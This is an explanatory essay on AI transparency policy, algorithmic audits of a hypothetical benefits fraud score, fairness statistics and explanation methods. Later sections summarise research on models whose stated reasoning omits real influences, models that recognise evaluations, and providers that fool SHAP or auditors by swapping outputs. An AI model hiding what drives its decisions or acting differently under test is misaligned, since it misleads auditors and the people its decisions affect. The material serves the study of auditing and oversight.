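The commission left lawmakers to write the test for assigning systems to levels, so it's uncertain which level the fraud score would have been given. At level 4, residents might have learned that changes of address count against an applicant, and could have argued about whether they should. They will learn less than that from the AI Act's public database. But publishing the weights works best for a simple formula, and residents would learn little from it about a model with several hundred thousand weights.

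The published risk assessment was perhaps more useful. From level 2 upwards, it would cover data quality and the system's error rates, including rates for particular groups. Residents could use those figures without understanding the model.

The Data Ethics Commission also wanted to extend the GDPR's right to information about a system's logic to all profiling, whether or not a decision followed. The benefits office could then no longer avoid giving this information by having a caseworker look at the file. AlgorithmWatch welcomed much of the report, including access for journalists and researchers, but saw a loophole at the top of the scale, where an operator might escape a partial ban by adding a human who simply approves whatever the system recommends.

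The commission asked for an EU regulation rather than a German law, and the AI Act is roughly that. The Act also grades systems by risk, but it doesn't require a live connection or the publication of weights. In April 2020 the consumer federation vzbv (2020) judged that both the German government and the EU were falling well short of the recommendations, apparently under strong pressure from business. It called much of the public's distrust of algorithmic systems justified. On that view, people reasonably distrust systems when they can't check them for themselves, and a government shouldn't try to talk them out of it.

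By December 2020, the German Federal Government supported the European Commission's White Paper on AI. The government still described traceability and verifiability as key to trust in public administration, and the OECD later repeated this link with approval in an assessment of Germany's policy. But the government also wanted rules that would "encourage rather than hamper innovation".

### Seals and certificates

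A seal is a milder measure. A company applies for it, an assessor checks the company or its product against set criteria, and the mark is meant to reassure customers.

Malta went furthest in applying this to AI. Its Digital Innovation Authority offered voluntary certification for AI systems developed in an ethical, transparent and socially responsible manner. Van Roy and colleagues describe the certificate as "valuable recognition in the marketplace", so it was meant to help the companies that earned it as well as the public. The authority has since become one of Malta's supervisors under the AI Act, and its oversight in that role is compulsory.

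Denmark's seal, which came onto the market in 2021, is also voluntary. It covers a company's IT security and responsible use of data, so it certifies the company more than any particular algorithm. Since January 2021, Denmark has also legally required its largest companies to report on data ethics in their annual accounts. They must state their policy or explain why they have none, but the law doesn't set a standard for the policy. Spain was still considering a seal in 2021. It then moved towards compulsory supervision and created a national AI agency in 2023, before the AI Act required one.

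Germany's work on certification illustrates how hard the criteria are to write. Sicking, Volmer and colleagues proposed auditing six areas: autonomy and control, fairness, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. According to the science news service idw, the experts planned an inspection catalogue for early 2020 with help from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Users would have to be able to interpret, trace and reproduce an application's results fully. Few complex models could meet that demand if inspectors applied it literally. The catalogue appeared in 2021. Meanwhile, the German standards institute, DIN, worked on gaps in the standards themselves. Its *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* (2023) expanded a first edition from November 2020. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a foundation, proposed another label, with risk classes that took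 into account how much the affected person depends on the decision, for example when someone needs a benefit to pay rent.

All of these schemes have the same weakness as a basis for public trust, which is that companies that expect to fail don't apply. Suppose ten of a hundred vendors of fraud software seek a seal and all ten pass. Buyers learn something about those ten, but they can't tell whether another vendor lacks a seal because its product is bad, because it is small, or because nobody there had heard of the scheme. The benefits applicant doesn't buy the software, so a seal would protect her only if the office refused to buy software without one, and that protection would come mostly from the purchasing rule.

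### Openness about the state's own systems

Governments can be stricter about their own use of AI. Van Roy and colleagues single out Amsterdam and Helsinki, which set up public registers of the AI systems they use. The cities presented the registers as a way to make that use secure, responsible and transparent. Anyone could check the entries, but there was no fixed standard to check them against and no inspector assigned to read them. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, after a scandal over childcare benefits, but there was no general legal duty to use it.

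In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now held roundtables and interviews with officials, companies, academics and campaigners, most of whom supported public registers. They agreed most on transparency, as a way either to make AI trustworthy or to allow oversight, though some questioned whether it would lead to trust. Because the discussions were confidential, it isn't possible to tell whether the doubters were officials who had tried it or companies that didn't want to.

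Finland later went further. Since May 2023, its authorities may fully automate a decision only if the system follows rules that people wrote in advance, and they must tell the recipient that the decision was automated. A model trained on old case files therefore couldn't stop a Finnish applicant's payments by itself. Mission Villani had explained five years earlier that when a programmer writes the rules, one can always find out which rule produced the result, for example that a person's income was below the limit for a loan. Rule-based systems generally perform worse on tasks such as recognising images, but that disadvantage seems minor when deciding whether someone meets the conditions in a benefits law, which already consists of rules.

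The Finnish law was largely a response to constitutional concerns about legality and the responsibility of officials. Lawmakers didn't need a theory about public trust to justify it, and it is stricter than most of the measures that governments justified with one.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since April 2020. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns it to one of four impact levels, and publish the result. At higher levels, qualified experts must review the system, and anyone refused a benefit must receive a meaningful explanation. The Directive's stated aims are to reduce risk and make decisions more accurate, consistent and interpretable. Its weakness is that departments complete the questionnaire themselves. It also applies only to the federal government, so it wouldn't cover a city benefits office.

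### Britain's market for assurance and its proposed compact

The United Kingdom, outside the EU, relied on private firms to check AI systems. In December 2021 a government advisory centre published a plan for an "AI assurance" industry, in which companies would pay specialist firms to test, audit or certify their systems. The plan took financial auditing as its model and aimed for what the centre called "justified trust". Companies could mostly decide for themselves whether to buy an audit and which technical standard to use. By September 2025 the government had decided it was too early to certify the auditors officially, partly because the standards for doing so weren't mature. It proposed to begin with a voluntary code of ethics.

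A market for audits can develop skills faster than a ministry can, and France's experience suggests that everyone lacked those skills. But the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody else has to see the result unless a law or a customer requires it. Residents who already distrust the software company have little reason to be reassured by an auditor it hired.

The British government now wants an approach to the most advanced AI that depends less on companies' goodwill. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out guardrails under which developers would disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers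 manage those risks. People would also have to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The fourth guardrail is that the public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm".

The compact is so far only a proposal. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, and until then the experts have nothing definite to check against. Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent, and has offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The compact is aimed at the danger Burnham fears, that systems will improve themselves beyond human control. This differs from the danger at the benefits office, and the compact's experts would probably never review an unfair fraud score from an ordinary model. The compact treats disclosure and outside checks mainly as conditions for keeping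 control of AI, with public confidence as one of several aims.

### Trust as a means to adoption

In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) object that government policy documents increasingly treat public trust as a resource that a country needs, like data, before it can deploy AI. Whether a system deserves that trust then gets less attention.

Mission Villani worried that distrust would hold back AI. The German government called standards the basis of public confidence and introduced its plans for them with the remark that "those who set the standards determine the market". Malta planned to spend a million euros a year on promotion and outreach, which might raise trust without improving any AI system. Participants in Access Now's discussions used the term "ethics-washing" for policy that lets dangerous applications go ahead under a trustworthy label.

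In its 2020 update, the German Federal Government reported that trust in AI was growing, citing a survey in which the share of Germans who could imagine communicating with AI rose from 58 per cent in 2018 to 83 per cent in 2019. But being able to imagine communicating with AI does not show a willingness to rely on it for decisions about one's benefits. If the figure did measure trust, it would pose a problem for the strategy, because trust would have risen by 25 percentage points in a year when Germany had introduced none of the audits it was considering.

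The same document casts some doubt on the idea that distrust held AI back. It cites a finding that only 6 per cent of German companies used AI, and its first remedy is to teach skills to smaller firms.

Governments argue that adoption and protection go together. Denmark and 13 other EU member states argued this in a joint paper to the European Commission in October 2020, subtitled "two sides of the same coin". People benefit from AI only if somebody uses it, and safety is a good reason to use it. South Korea named both aims in the title of its Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trust, in force since January 2026. Operators of "high-impact" AI must notify users and be ready to explain the main criteria behind a result as far as technically possible, though the government has promised at least a year without fines. Some strategies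 also discuss trust more carefully than critics suggest. Germany's 2018 strategy promised people a "justified level of confidence" in AI products, which is close to calibrated trust.

An audit's findings can be sound whatever the government's motive for commissioning it. If the French experts had found that a recruitment site offered women lower salaries, the finding would have been just as sound had the government paid for the test to sell more AI. But motive can affect which tests a government chooses and whether it publishes bad results. A government that wants calibrated trust should publish an audit showing that the fraud score is unreliable, while one that mainly wants adoption has a reason to keep the audit confidential or to choose an instrument that rarely produces bad results.

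Voluntary seals are open to criticism because they show the public which companies passed, but not which ones failed or stayed away. This criticism applies with some force to the 14 governments, which favoured voluntary labelling. It applies much less to the Data Ethics Commission, which wanted operators to publish their error rates whether or not the figures were good.

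## What technical tests show about explaining and auditing decisions

Published error rates help residents only if they are accurate, and a letter explaining a score of 81 helps the applicant only if it gives the reasons that produced the score. Researchers can test the accuracy of both without asking anyone about trust. So far, audits that compare how a system treats different groups have done fairly well, provided the auditor gets enough data, while explanations of single decisions have done worse.

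### Auditing the fraud score

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to check the benefits office's fraud score. The auditor has to choose a specific standard before opening any files, because nobody can measure whether a score is "fair" in general. One standard might be that the score flags honest part-time workers no more than 1.25 times as often as honest full-time workers. Another might be the company's own claim that nine in ten people who score above 75 have committed fraud. The score could meet either standard and fail the other.

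The auditor also has to decide what counts as part of the system. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools left open whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole process around it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). At the benefits office, the wider audit would include the cut-off of 75 and what caseworkers do with a high score.

Next, the auditor asks the company for its records of training and testing, and the office for a log of each score, the model version that produced it and what the caseworker then did. These records may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and a waste of time. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited five years of shortlisting at Barcelona's public employment service, about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Staff searched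 a commercial platform and drew up shortlists from the results. Nobody recorded why staff chose particular search terms, whom the search filtered out or why staff rejected a candidate, and the vendor withheld its matching method from both the agency and the auditor. Galdón-Clavell could measure who reached the shortlists but couldn't inspect the choices that put them there.

Then the auditor samples decisions. The files that the office has already investigated are the easiest to get, but they all come from people who scored above the cut-off of 75. They can show how many honest people the office flagged, but not how much fraud it missed. To estimate the missed fraud, somebody has to investigate a random sample of people who scored below the cut-off.

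*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The auditors had data on 298,882 students, but knew whether the claim was true for only the 3,179 whom the agency had reviewed by hand. They therefore compared how often the algorithm rated different groups as high risk, rather than how often it was wrong about them.

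To test the model itself, the auditor runs the sampled files through it again and checks whether the results match the logged scores. The auditor can then change one fact at a time, for example by replacing two part-time jobs with one full-time job at the same income, and see whether the score changes.

An audit report should let readers judge how far to rely on it. Diakopoulos expects a strong audit to state its questions, its thresholds and the limits of its sample. Under the criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an auditor who leaves a small group out of the analysis must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and selection rate. These disclosures don't help readers if the report is never published. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American government's model for predicting which children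 are at risk. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

If the company repairs the model, the auditor should repeat the tests on new files, because the company could have adjusted the model just enough to pass on the old ones. Results can also change without any repair. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked at a single year might have reported a serious problem or almost none, depending on the year.

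### What each kind of access reveals

How much of this the auditor can do depends on what the company and the office hand over.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish about the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit files and see scores | Whether scores differ between groups, and how they change when one fact changes |
| Grey-box | Logs and settings of the system in use | What happened to a particular applicant, under which version and cut-off |
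| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | How the model computed a score, and whether its answers to the auditor are genuine |
| Training data and development records | Past cases, their labels, and the company's own tests | Whether the model learned a bias from earlier investigators, and what the company knew before the sale |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it separately as "outside-the-box" access. Separating them makes sense here because even a complete set of weights doesn't show where the labels came from. If investigators checked part-time workers twice as often as others, they would find more fraud among them, and the model would learn to treat part-time work as a sign of fraud. The child-welfare auditors found that many children suffered severe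 violations of their rights without ever entering a separation programme, sometimes only because there was no room. They recommended telling every user of the model that children outside the programmes may also have suffered such violations. An outsider who could only submit test cases would have had little chance of discovering this.

Running more test queries can help an auditor more than gaining access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and had simulated auditors estimate how differently each one treated two groups. When the auditor had a reasonably powerful analysis program, more test queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. The exact figures won't apply to a real benefits system,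 but the reason for them probably will. A gap between groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

That changes if the company cheats. In another of their experiments, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's output for a different person, chosen to look plausible. At the benefits office, the auditor might submit a part-time worker's file and receive the score of a similar full-time worker. An auditor who saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance at telling false answers from honest ones, however many queries they made. When the auditor could see the raw scores and the model's inner layers, the chance that they rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one rose from 50 to roughly 69 per cent on average. Black-box access therefore seems enough to measure a disparity only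 if the company is honest.

Companies resist deeper access because of trade secrets, and offices resist it because the files contain personal data. Both can often let an auditor compute results without handing over the underlying material. DUO's auditors needed to know students' origins, which the agency didn't hold. The national statistics office calculated totals in a secure environment, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. From these totals, Holstege and colleagues estimated that 41 per cent of the students in the cluster with the most high-risk ratings had a non-European migration background, compared with 10 per cent in the cluster with the fewest. They never saw any individual student's origin, but they could only estimate the percentages.

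Totals can even be better evidence than a small set of individual files. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits using American data on reoffending and health insurance. Some simulations used differential privacy, which adds random noise to the totals to hide whether any particular person is included. With more than 5,000 people in the data, the noisy totals were still reliable under quite strong privacy settings, while small samples of individual records were less reliable. When a model was 7 percentage points more likely to label Black defendants than white defendants as future reoffenders, over a tenth of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 showed a bias against white defendants instead.

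An office that offers the auditor 500 anonymised files may look more cooperative than one that offers only totals, yet provide worse evidence. But an auditor who gets only totals has to trust whoever added them up, and can't use them to pursue a question that comes up later.

### When a disparity could be chance

Suppose the benefits office also uses the score to select low-risk applicants for faster payment. It selects 200 of 1,000 full-time workers, or 20 per cent, and 30 of 200 part-time workers, or 15 per cent. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one, is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75.

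American employment guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a threshold, but an auditor could borrow the American one, which the office fails. However, under the guidelines, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

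A standard way to check is to calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval on the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(0.75) ± 1.96 × √(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/200 − 1/1000)

The square root is about 0.18. Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.07. The data are compatible with part-time workers having anywhere from just over half the chance of selection that full-time workers had to a slightly better chance, so the audit can't settle whether the disparity is real. If the office had selected ten more part-time workers, the two rates would have been equal.

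It would be just as wrong for the office to announce that the audit had found no bias. The auditor needs more data. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.67 to 0.84. The auditor could then be confident that part-time workers did worse, but not that the true ratio was below 0.8. Disparities are hardest to prove for small minorities, however badly a system treats them. In Barcelona, non-binary candidates reached shortlists at 0.295 times the rate of men, but there were only 285 of them, and Galdón-Clavell treats the estimate with caution.

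That audit also shows how an overall figure can hide a gap in a subgroup. Men's and women's overall results were statistically indistinguishable, but in the middle salary range women's ratio was 0.786, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But an auditor who checks many subgroups will find some gaps by chance, so the number of comparisons matters as well as the size of each gap.

The impact ratio is popular partly because, as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out, an auditor can calculate it without knowing which decisions were right. Its main weakness is that it therefore can't show whether one group is subject to more wrong decisions. If the office investigates 100 of every 1,000 workers in both groups, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if 80 of the full-time workers it investigates have cheated and only 40 of the part-time workers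 have, it investigates 20 honest full-time workers and 60 honest part-time workers.

### Dividing a score among its causes

None of this tells the applicant why she scored 81. The usual way to answer that for a complex model is feature attribution, which gives each fact about her a share of the score. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a feature *i*, such as debt, the Shapley value is:

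φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that excludes feature *i*, and the sum covers all such sets. v(S) is the score when the model is given only the features in *S*. The last bracket is what feature *i* adds to the score when it joins the set, and the first is a weight. In effect, the formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes.

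For example, a simplified score might use only two features, debt and a certain postcode. The score is 10 with neither, 30 with debt alone, 20 with the postcode alone, and 60 with both.

| Order | Debt adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| Postcode first | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley method attributes 30 points of the 50-point rise to debt and 20 to the postcode. Debt alone would have added 20 points, and the postcode alone 10. The other 20 points arise because the model rates the combination as especially suspicious, and the method splits them evenly between the two factors. A letter that reported "debt 30, postcode 20" would be correct, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that the postcode adds only 10 points for someone without debts.

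Real models have more features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features give more than a million sets, so programs usually estimate the values. Leaving out a feature such as someone's debt is also difficult, because the model can't run with a blank. SHAP fills the gap with an average over possible values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this choice substantially affects the results, and that correlated features can distort them.

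Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give cases in which SHAP's result is plainly misleading. In one of them, rescaled here to a fraud score, anyone with debts scores 60, wherever they live. People without debts score 70 in a certain postcode and 30 elsewhere. For an applicant with debts in that postcode, only her debts matter, since moving house wouldn't change her score. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 55. Learning about her debts first raises the estimate from 55 to 60, while learning about them after the postcode lowers it from 65 to 60. These two changes average to zero, so SHAP attributes nothing to her debts and all 5 points above the average to her postcode.

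The arithmetic correctly shows how her score differs from the average, but she probably wants to know what would have changed it. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the averages with a logical test of which features are enough to determine the prediction.

Even a flawless attribution describes the model without justifying the decision. Telling someone "Your postcode added 20 points" doesn't show whether people in that postcode commit more fraud or, if they do, whether the office may hold the neighbours' conduct against that person. If the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the decision is discriminatory even though the letter explains the score accurately.

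### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation tells a person which change in the facts would have led to a different decision. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in the credit case. It's easier to understand than a list of how much each factor contributed, and it needn't reveal how the model works. But people tend to draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

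*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 dollars in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to 14,000 dollars. She saves the money over two years and reapplies at 34 with a higher salary, assuming that neither her age nor her raise will count against her. She would probably be right if the bank used a simple model, but with a complex one the advice may hold only for a 32-year-old on exactly her old salary. She has no way of knowing which kind of model the bank uses.

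Günther and colleagues propose that a bank state the limits of its advice to applicants. In their example, which uses a small decision tree and German credit data, the applicant receives a card with advice to save 100 marks. According to the card, saving more is fine and housing makes no difference, but opening a checking account or changing jobs may undo the benefit. Such a card makes the provider responsible for knowing the limits of the explanation. If the model is so erratic that the advice is useless, the card should show that too.

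The benefits applicant can't undo three changes of address, so for her a counterfactual is mainly a way to spot mistakes.

An office could also use a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a table of points, instead of explaining a complex one after the fact. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. DUO's algorithm, for example, gave students between 0 and 180 points based on their type of education, their age and how far they lived from their parents, and a clerk could have worked out the score by hand.

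According to Holstege and colleagues, this simple scheme scored over 350,000 students and contributed to indirect discrimination for more than ten years before anybody noticed. Vocational students and students living near their parents got more points, and both groups included more people with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation. Because the rules were readable, investigators could see which ones contributed to the discrimination once they had figures on students' origins. But reading the rules hadn't been enough to reveal the discrimination. That seems to me a strong reason to require outcome audits even for models that need no explaining.

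### Whether explanations match what the model did

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Günther and colleagues recount that by 2020, before today's language models, researchers had shown that a dishonest provider could manipulate the explanation tool SHAP. SHAP tests a model on artificial combinations of facts, which a model can learn to recognise. The model could then discriminate against real applicants but give fair outputs when SHAP tested it. Researchers called the wider practice of making an unfair model look fair "fairwashing". The DUO scandal did not depend on such manipulation, but the early experiments showed that a reassuring explanation isn't evidence of a fair model if the party under suspicion produced it.

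Language models write out their reasoning in fluent prose. If the software company replaced its fraud score with a language model that reads the whole file, the office could copy the model's reasoning into its letters. Researchers have tested whether such reasoning, often called a chain of thought, mentions what influenced the answer.

In a common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions that influence. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended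 more on model family and training than on size.

Young also compared the models' working notes with the answers they gave to users. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the notes but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. An office that kept only the answers would lose much of the evidence. These percentages are inexact, since Young found elsewhere that classifying the same responses in different ways shifted the overall rate by up to 12.9 percentage points.

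In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models applications for jobs, loans and university places, which are closer to benefits decisions than exam questions with hints are. They changed one detail at a time and looked for details that shifted decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. When they added a sentence about belonging to a minority religion to loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate rose by 3.7 percentage points. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in one version and a minor concern in the other. In many other cases, though, the model openly cited a detail that influenced its decision.

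The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Mayne, Kang and colleagues reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had other models make such predictions for 18 language models, with and without the explanations. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors, depending on the model. For comparison, raising accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent would remove a quarter of the errors. Models also explained their own behaviour better than other, even stronger, models could.

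But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men. This failure is especially bad for an applicant, who would plan her appeal around a principle the model doesn't follow.

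The two sets of results are compatible, because stated reasons contain real information on average but still omit some influences that a regulator would care about. An auditor can use stated reasons to decide what to test, but shouldn't accept them as a substitute for testing.

It's unclear how far better models will solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to name a change to the input that would alter their own prediction, and success rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw improvement with size in two families of open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced. The task also matters. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the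 answer, and some models keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on one. Written reasons may therefore matter least to the result in easy cases, such as a simple benefits file.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, an auditor with white-box access could try to read its internal calculations directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that this approach can identify some of the calculations behind a particular output but usually can't show that it has found all of them. Most methods explain how a language model chose a single word or part of a word. A decision letter contains hundreds of words, and the calculations behind it may be spread across the whole model. The review concludes that a clear gap remains between such explanations and guarantees of safety.

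Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating the internal numbers of the company's Claude models into sentences. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding test, the translations indicated that the model had recognised it was being evaluated. That could be valuable to an auditor, because a system that recognises tests might behave better during them. Dubach also warns that the translations can contain false claims, so an auditor would need to confirm them by other means.

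Simpler detectors have a similar weakness. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to detect whether a reply was a lie from the internals of four language models. On the kind of lie used in training, the best-equipped detectors ranked a lie above an honest reply 99 per cent of the time. On new kinds of lies, the figure fell to 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. For one kind of lie, access to more of the model's internals made the detectors slightly worse, possibly because they had learned peculiarities of the training examples. The lower figure is more relevant to auditors, who rarely know in advance what kind of deception to expect.

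### Proofs about a model nobody discloses

Cryptography can make it possible to check some claims about a model without seeing it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The software company could prove that its model scores two groups at similar rates on a set of test files, while keeping the weights secret.

The procedure starts with a commitment, a kind of digital seal that would reveal if the company later swapped the model or its training data. In ZkAudit, a system that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the company also proves that the sealed model was trained on the sealed data. Auditors can then request calculations on both, and each answer comes with a proof that the company computed it correctly. This would stop the company from swapping one applicant's score for another's, a swap that black-box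 auditors couldn't detect in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues.

Such proofs require a lot of computation. According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), proofs of group fairness now work for models with tens of millions of weights. That would be enough for the benefits office's model, which has several hundred thousand, but not for the largest model in Young's tests, which has 685 billion. In industry, the more common alternative is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that runs the calculation and certifies which program it ran. An enclave is more practical, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof.

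A proof also covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. If the company picks the test files, it can choose unusually easy cases and produce a valid proof of a flattering figure. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) addresses such gaps between a certificate's assumptions and its use, and aims for a design in which even a hostile provider can't pass with a model that lacks the certified property. At the benefits office, the auditor would have to choose the files after the company had sealed the model. With each score, the office would also need a proof that the sealed model had produced it, because otherwise the company could certify one model and run another.

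## What theory says about whether openness produces trust

Openness creates trust only if people respond to it in a particular way, and theorists disagree about whether they do, or should. For example, a cryptographic proof could show that the office's fraud score treats two groups alike without making any resident less suspicious. Much of this debate began with courts, hospitals and governments, long before anyone applied it to AI.

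### Reasons to expect trust from openness

Procedural justice theory holds that people judge a decision by how an authority reached it as well as by its outcome. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker developed the idea in the 1970s. They thought people want to present their own evidence because it gives them a better chance of a fair result. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that a hearing also matters for its own sake, since an official who listens and gives reasons treats the person as a full member of the community. When Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their encounters with the police and courts, he found that fair treatment did more than a favourable outcome to make them see the authorities as legitimate.

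Suppose the office will stop the cleaner's payments either way. It could tell her only that it has stopped them, or it could list the three changes of address and give her two weeks to correct them. On this theory, she'll be more willing to accept the decision and deal with the office again if it does the second, even if her objection fails. The theory seems to suit AI well, because she can judge whether anyone answered her even though she can't judge whether 81 is the right score.

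The same mechanism could also produce undeserved trust, for example if the office invited objections but rejected them all unread. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, similarly worry that human oversight may reassure people even when the overseer has almost no effect on the outcome.

The accountability argument for openness is that people who can act unseen have less reason to act well. It doesn't depend on how people feel about what they are told. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) traces the ideal of openness to the Enlightenment, when writers came to hold that citizens can and should scrutinise their rulers. Sweden gave its people access to government documents in 1766.

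In a hypothetical example, testing the fraud score for bias costs the software company 200,000 euros, and a public scandal would cost it 2 million in lost contracts. If secrecy keeps the chance of exposure at 5 per cent, the expected loss is 100,000 euros, so the company saves money by skipping the tests. Disclosure that raises the chance to 20 per cent increases the expected loss to 400,000 euros, which makes testing the less expensive choice. Residents who understand this have a reason to trust the company even if they doubt its intentions.

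The argument holds only if exposure hurts those responsible, though. Aula and Erkkilä point out that knowing about a harm may achieve little if the harm is legal. They also see a tension between accountability and trust as policy goals, because a government that wants people to accept AI will weigh disclosure rules against faster adoption.

### Disclosure without understanding

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the goal should be well-placed trust, which is close to calibrated trust, rather than more trust. She doubted that disclosure alone would achieve this. Disclosure ends secrecy, but people can still deceive in public, and people who expect everything they write to be published may write more evasively. To place trust well, people need information they can assess and some way to question whoever supplied it.

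Laux and colleagues cite an example from O'Neill's work. The United Kingdom began requiring annual reports to Parliament on laboratory animal use, and the reports seemed only to increase mistrust of scientists and drug companies. By O'Neill's standard, the increased mistrust wasn't necessarily a failure, if readers had good grounds to oppose the experiments they learned about.

Her argument does not favour secrecy either. Laux and colleagues call it a "grave empirical fallacy" to conclude that secrecy creates trust just because openness sometimes doesn't. Her point about deception applies most to statements a company writes for the public. It is harder to mislead people with logs that a system writes automatically and that outsiders can compare with its behaviour.

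In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned whether looking inside a system amounts to understanding it. An algorithm works as part of an arrangement of people, data and institutions, and it keeps changing, so seeing the code at one moment may reveal little about how the arrangement behaves. Understanding may not help much if the people who see a problem have no power to correct it, and they may become cynical. Ananny and Crawford wanted people to examine the whole arrangement as well as the model. At the benefits office, that would mean examining the cut-off of 75 and the managers' targets along with the weights.

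Selective disclosure also risks creating what Aula and Erkkilä describe as a false sense of security. Too much disclosure can mislead too, because a huge data file may hide the few facts that matter. And published material often lacks a critical audience, meaning readers with the knowledge and resources to challenge it. Even a scheme as simple as the Dutch student finance agency's went unchallenged for years.

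Publication can be useful even with few readers, because one journalist or welfare adviser who finds a fault can act for thousands of applicants. But this depends on newsrooms and advice centres having such people, and a disclosure rule doesn't fund either.

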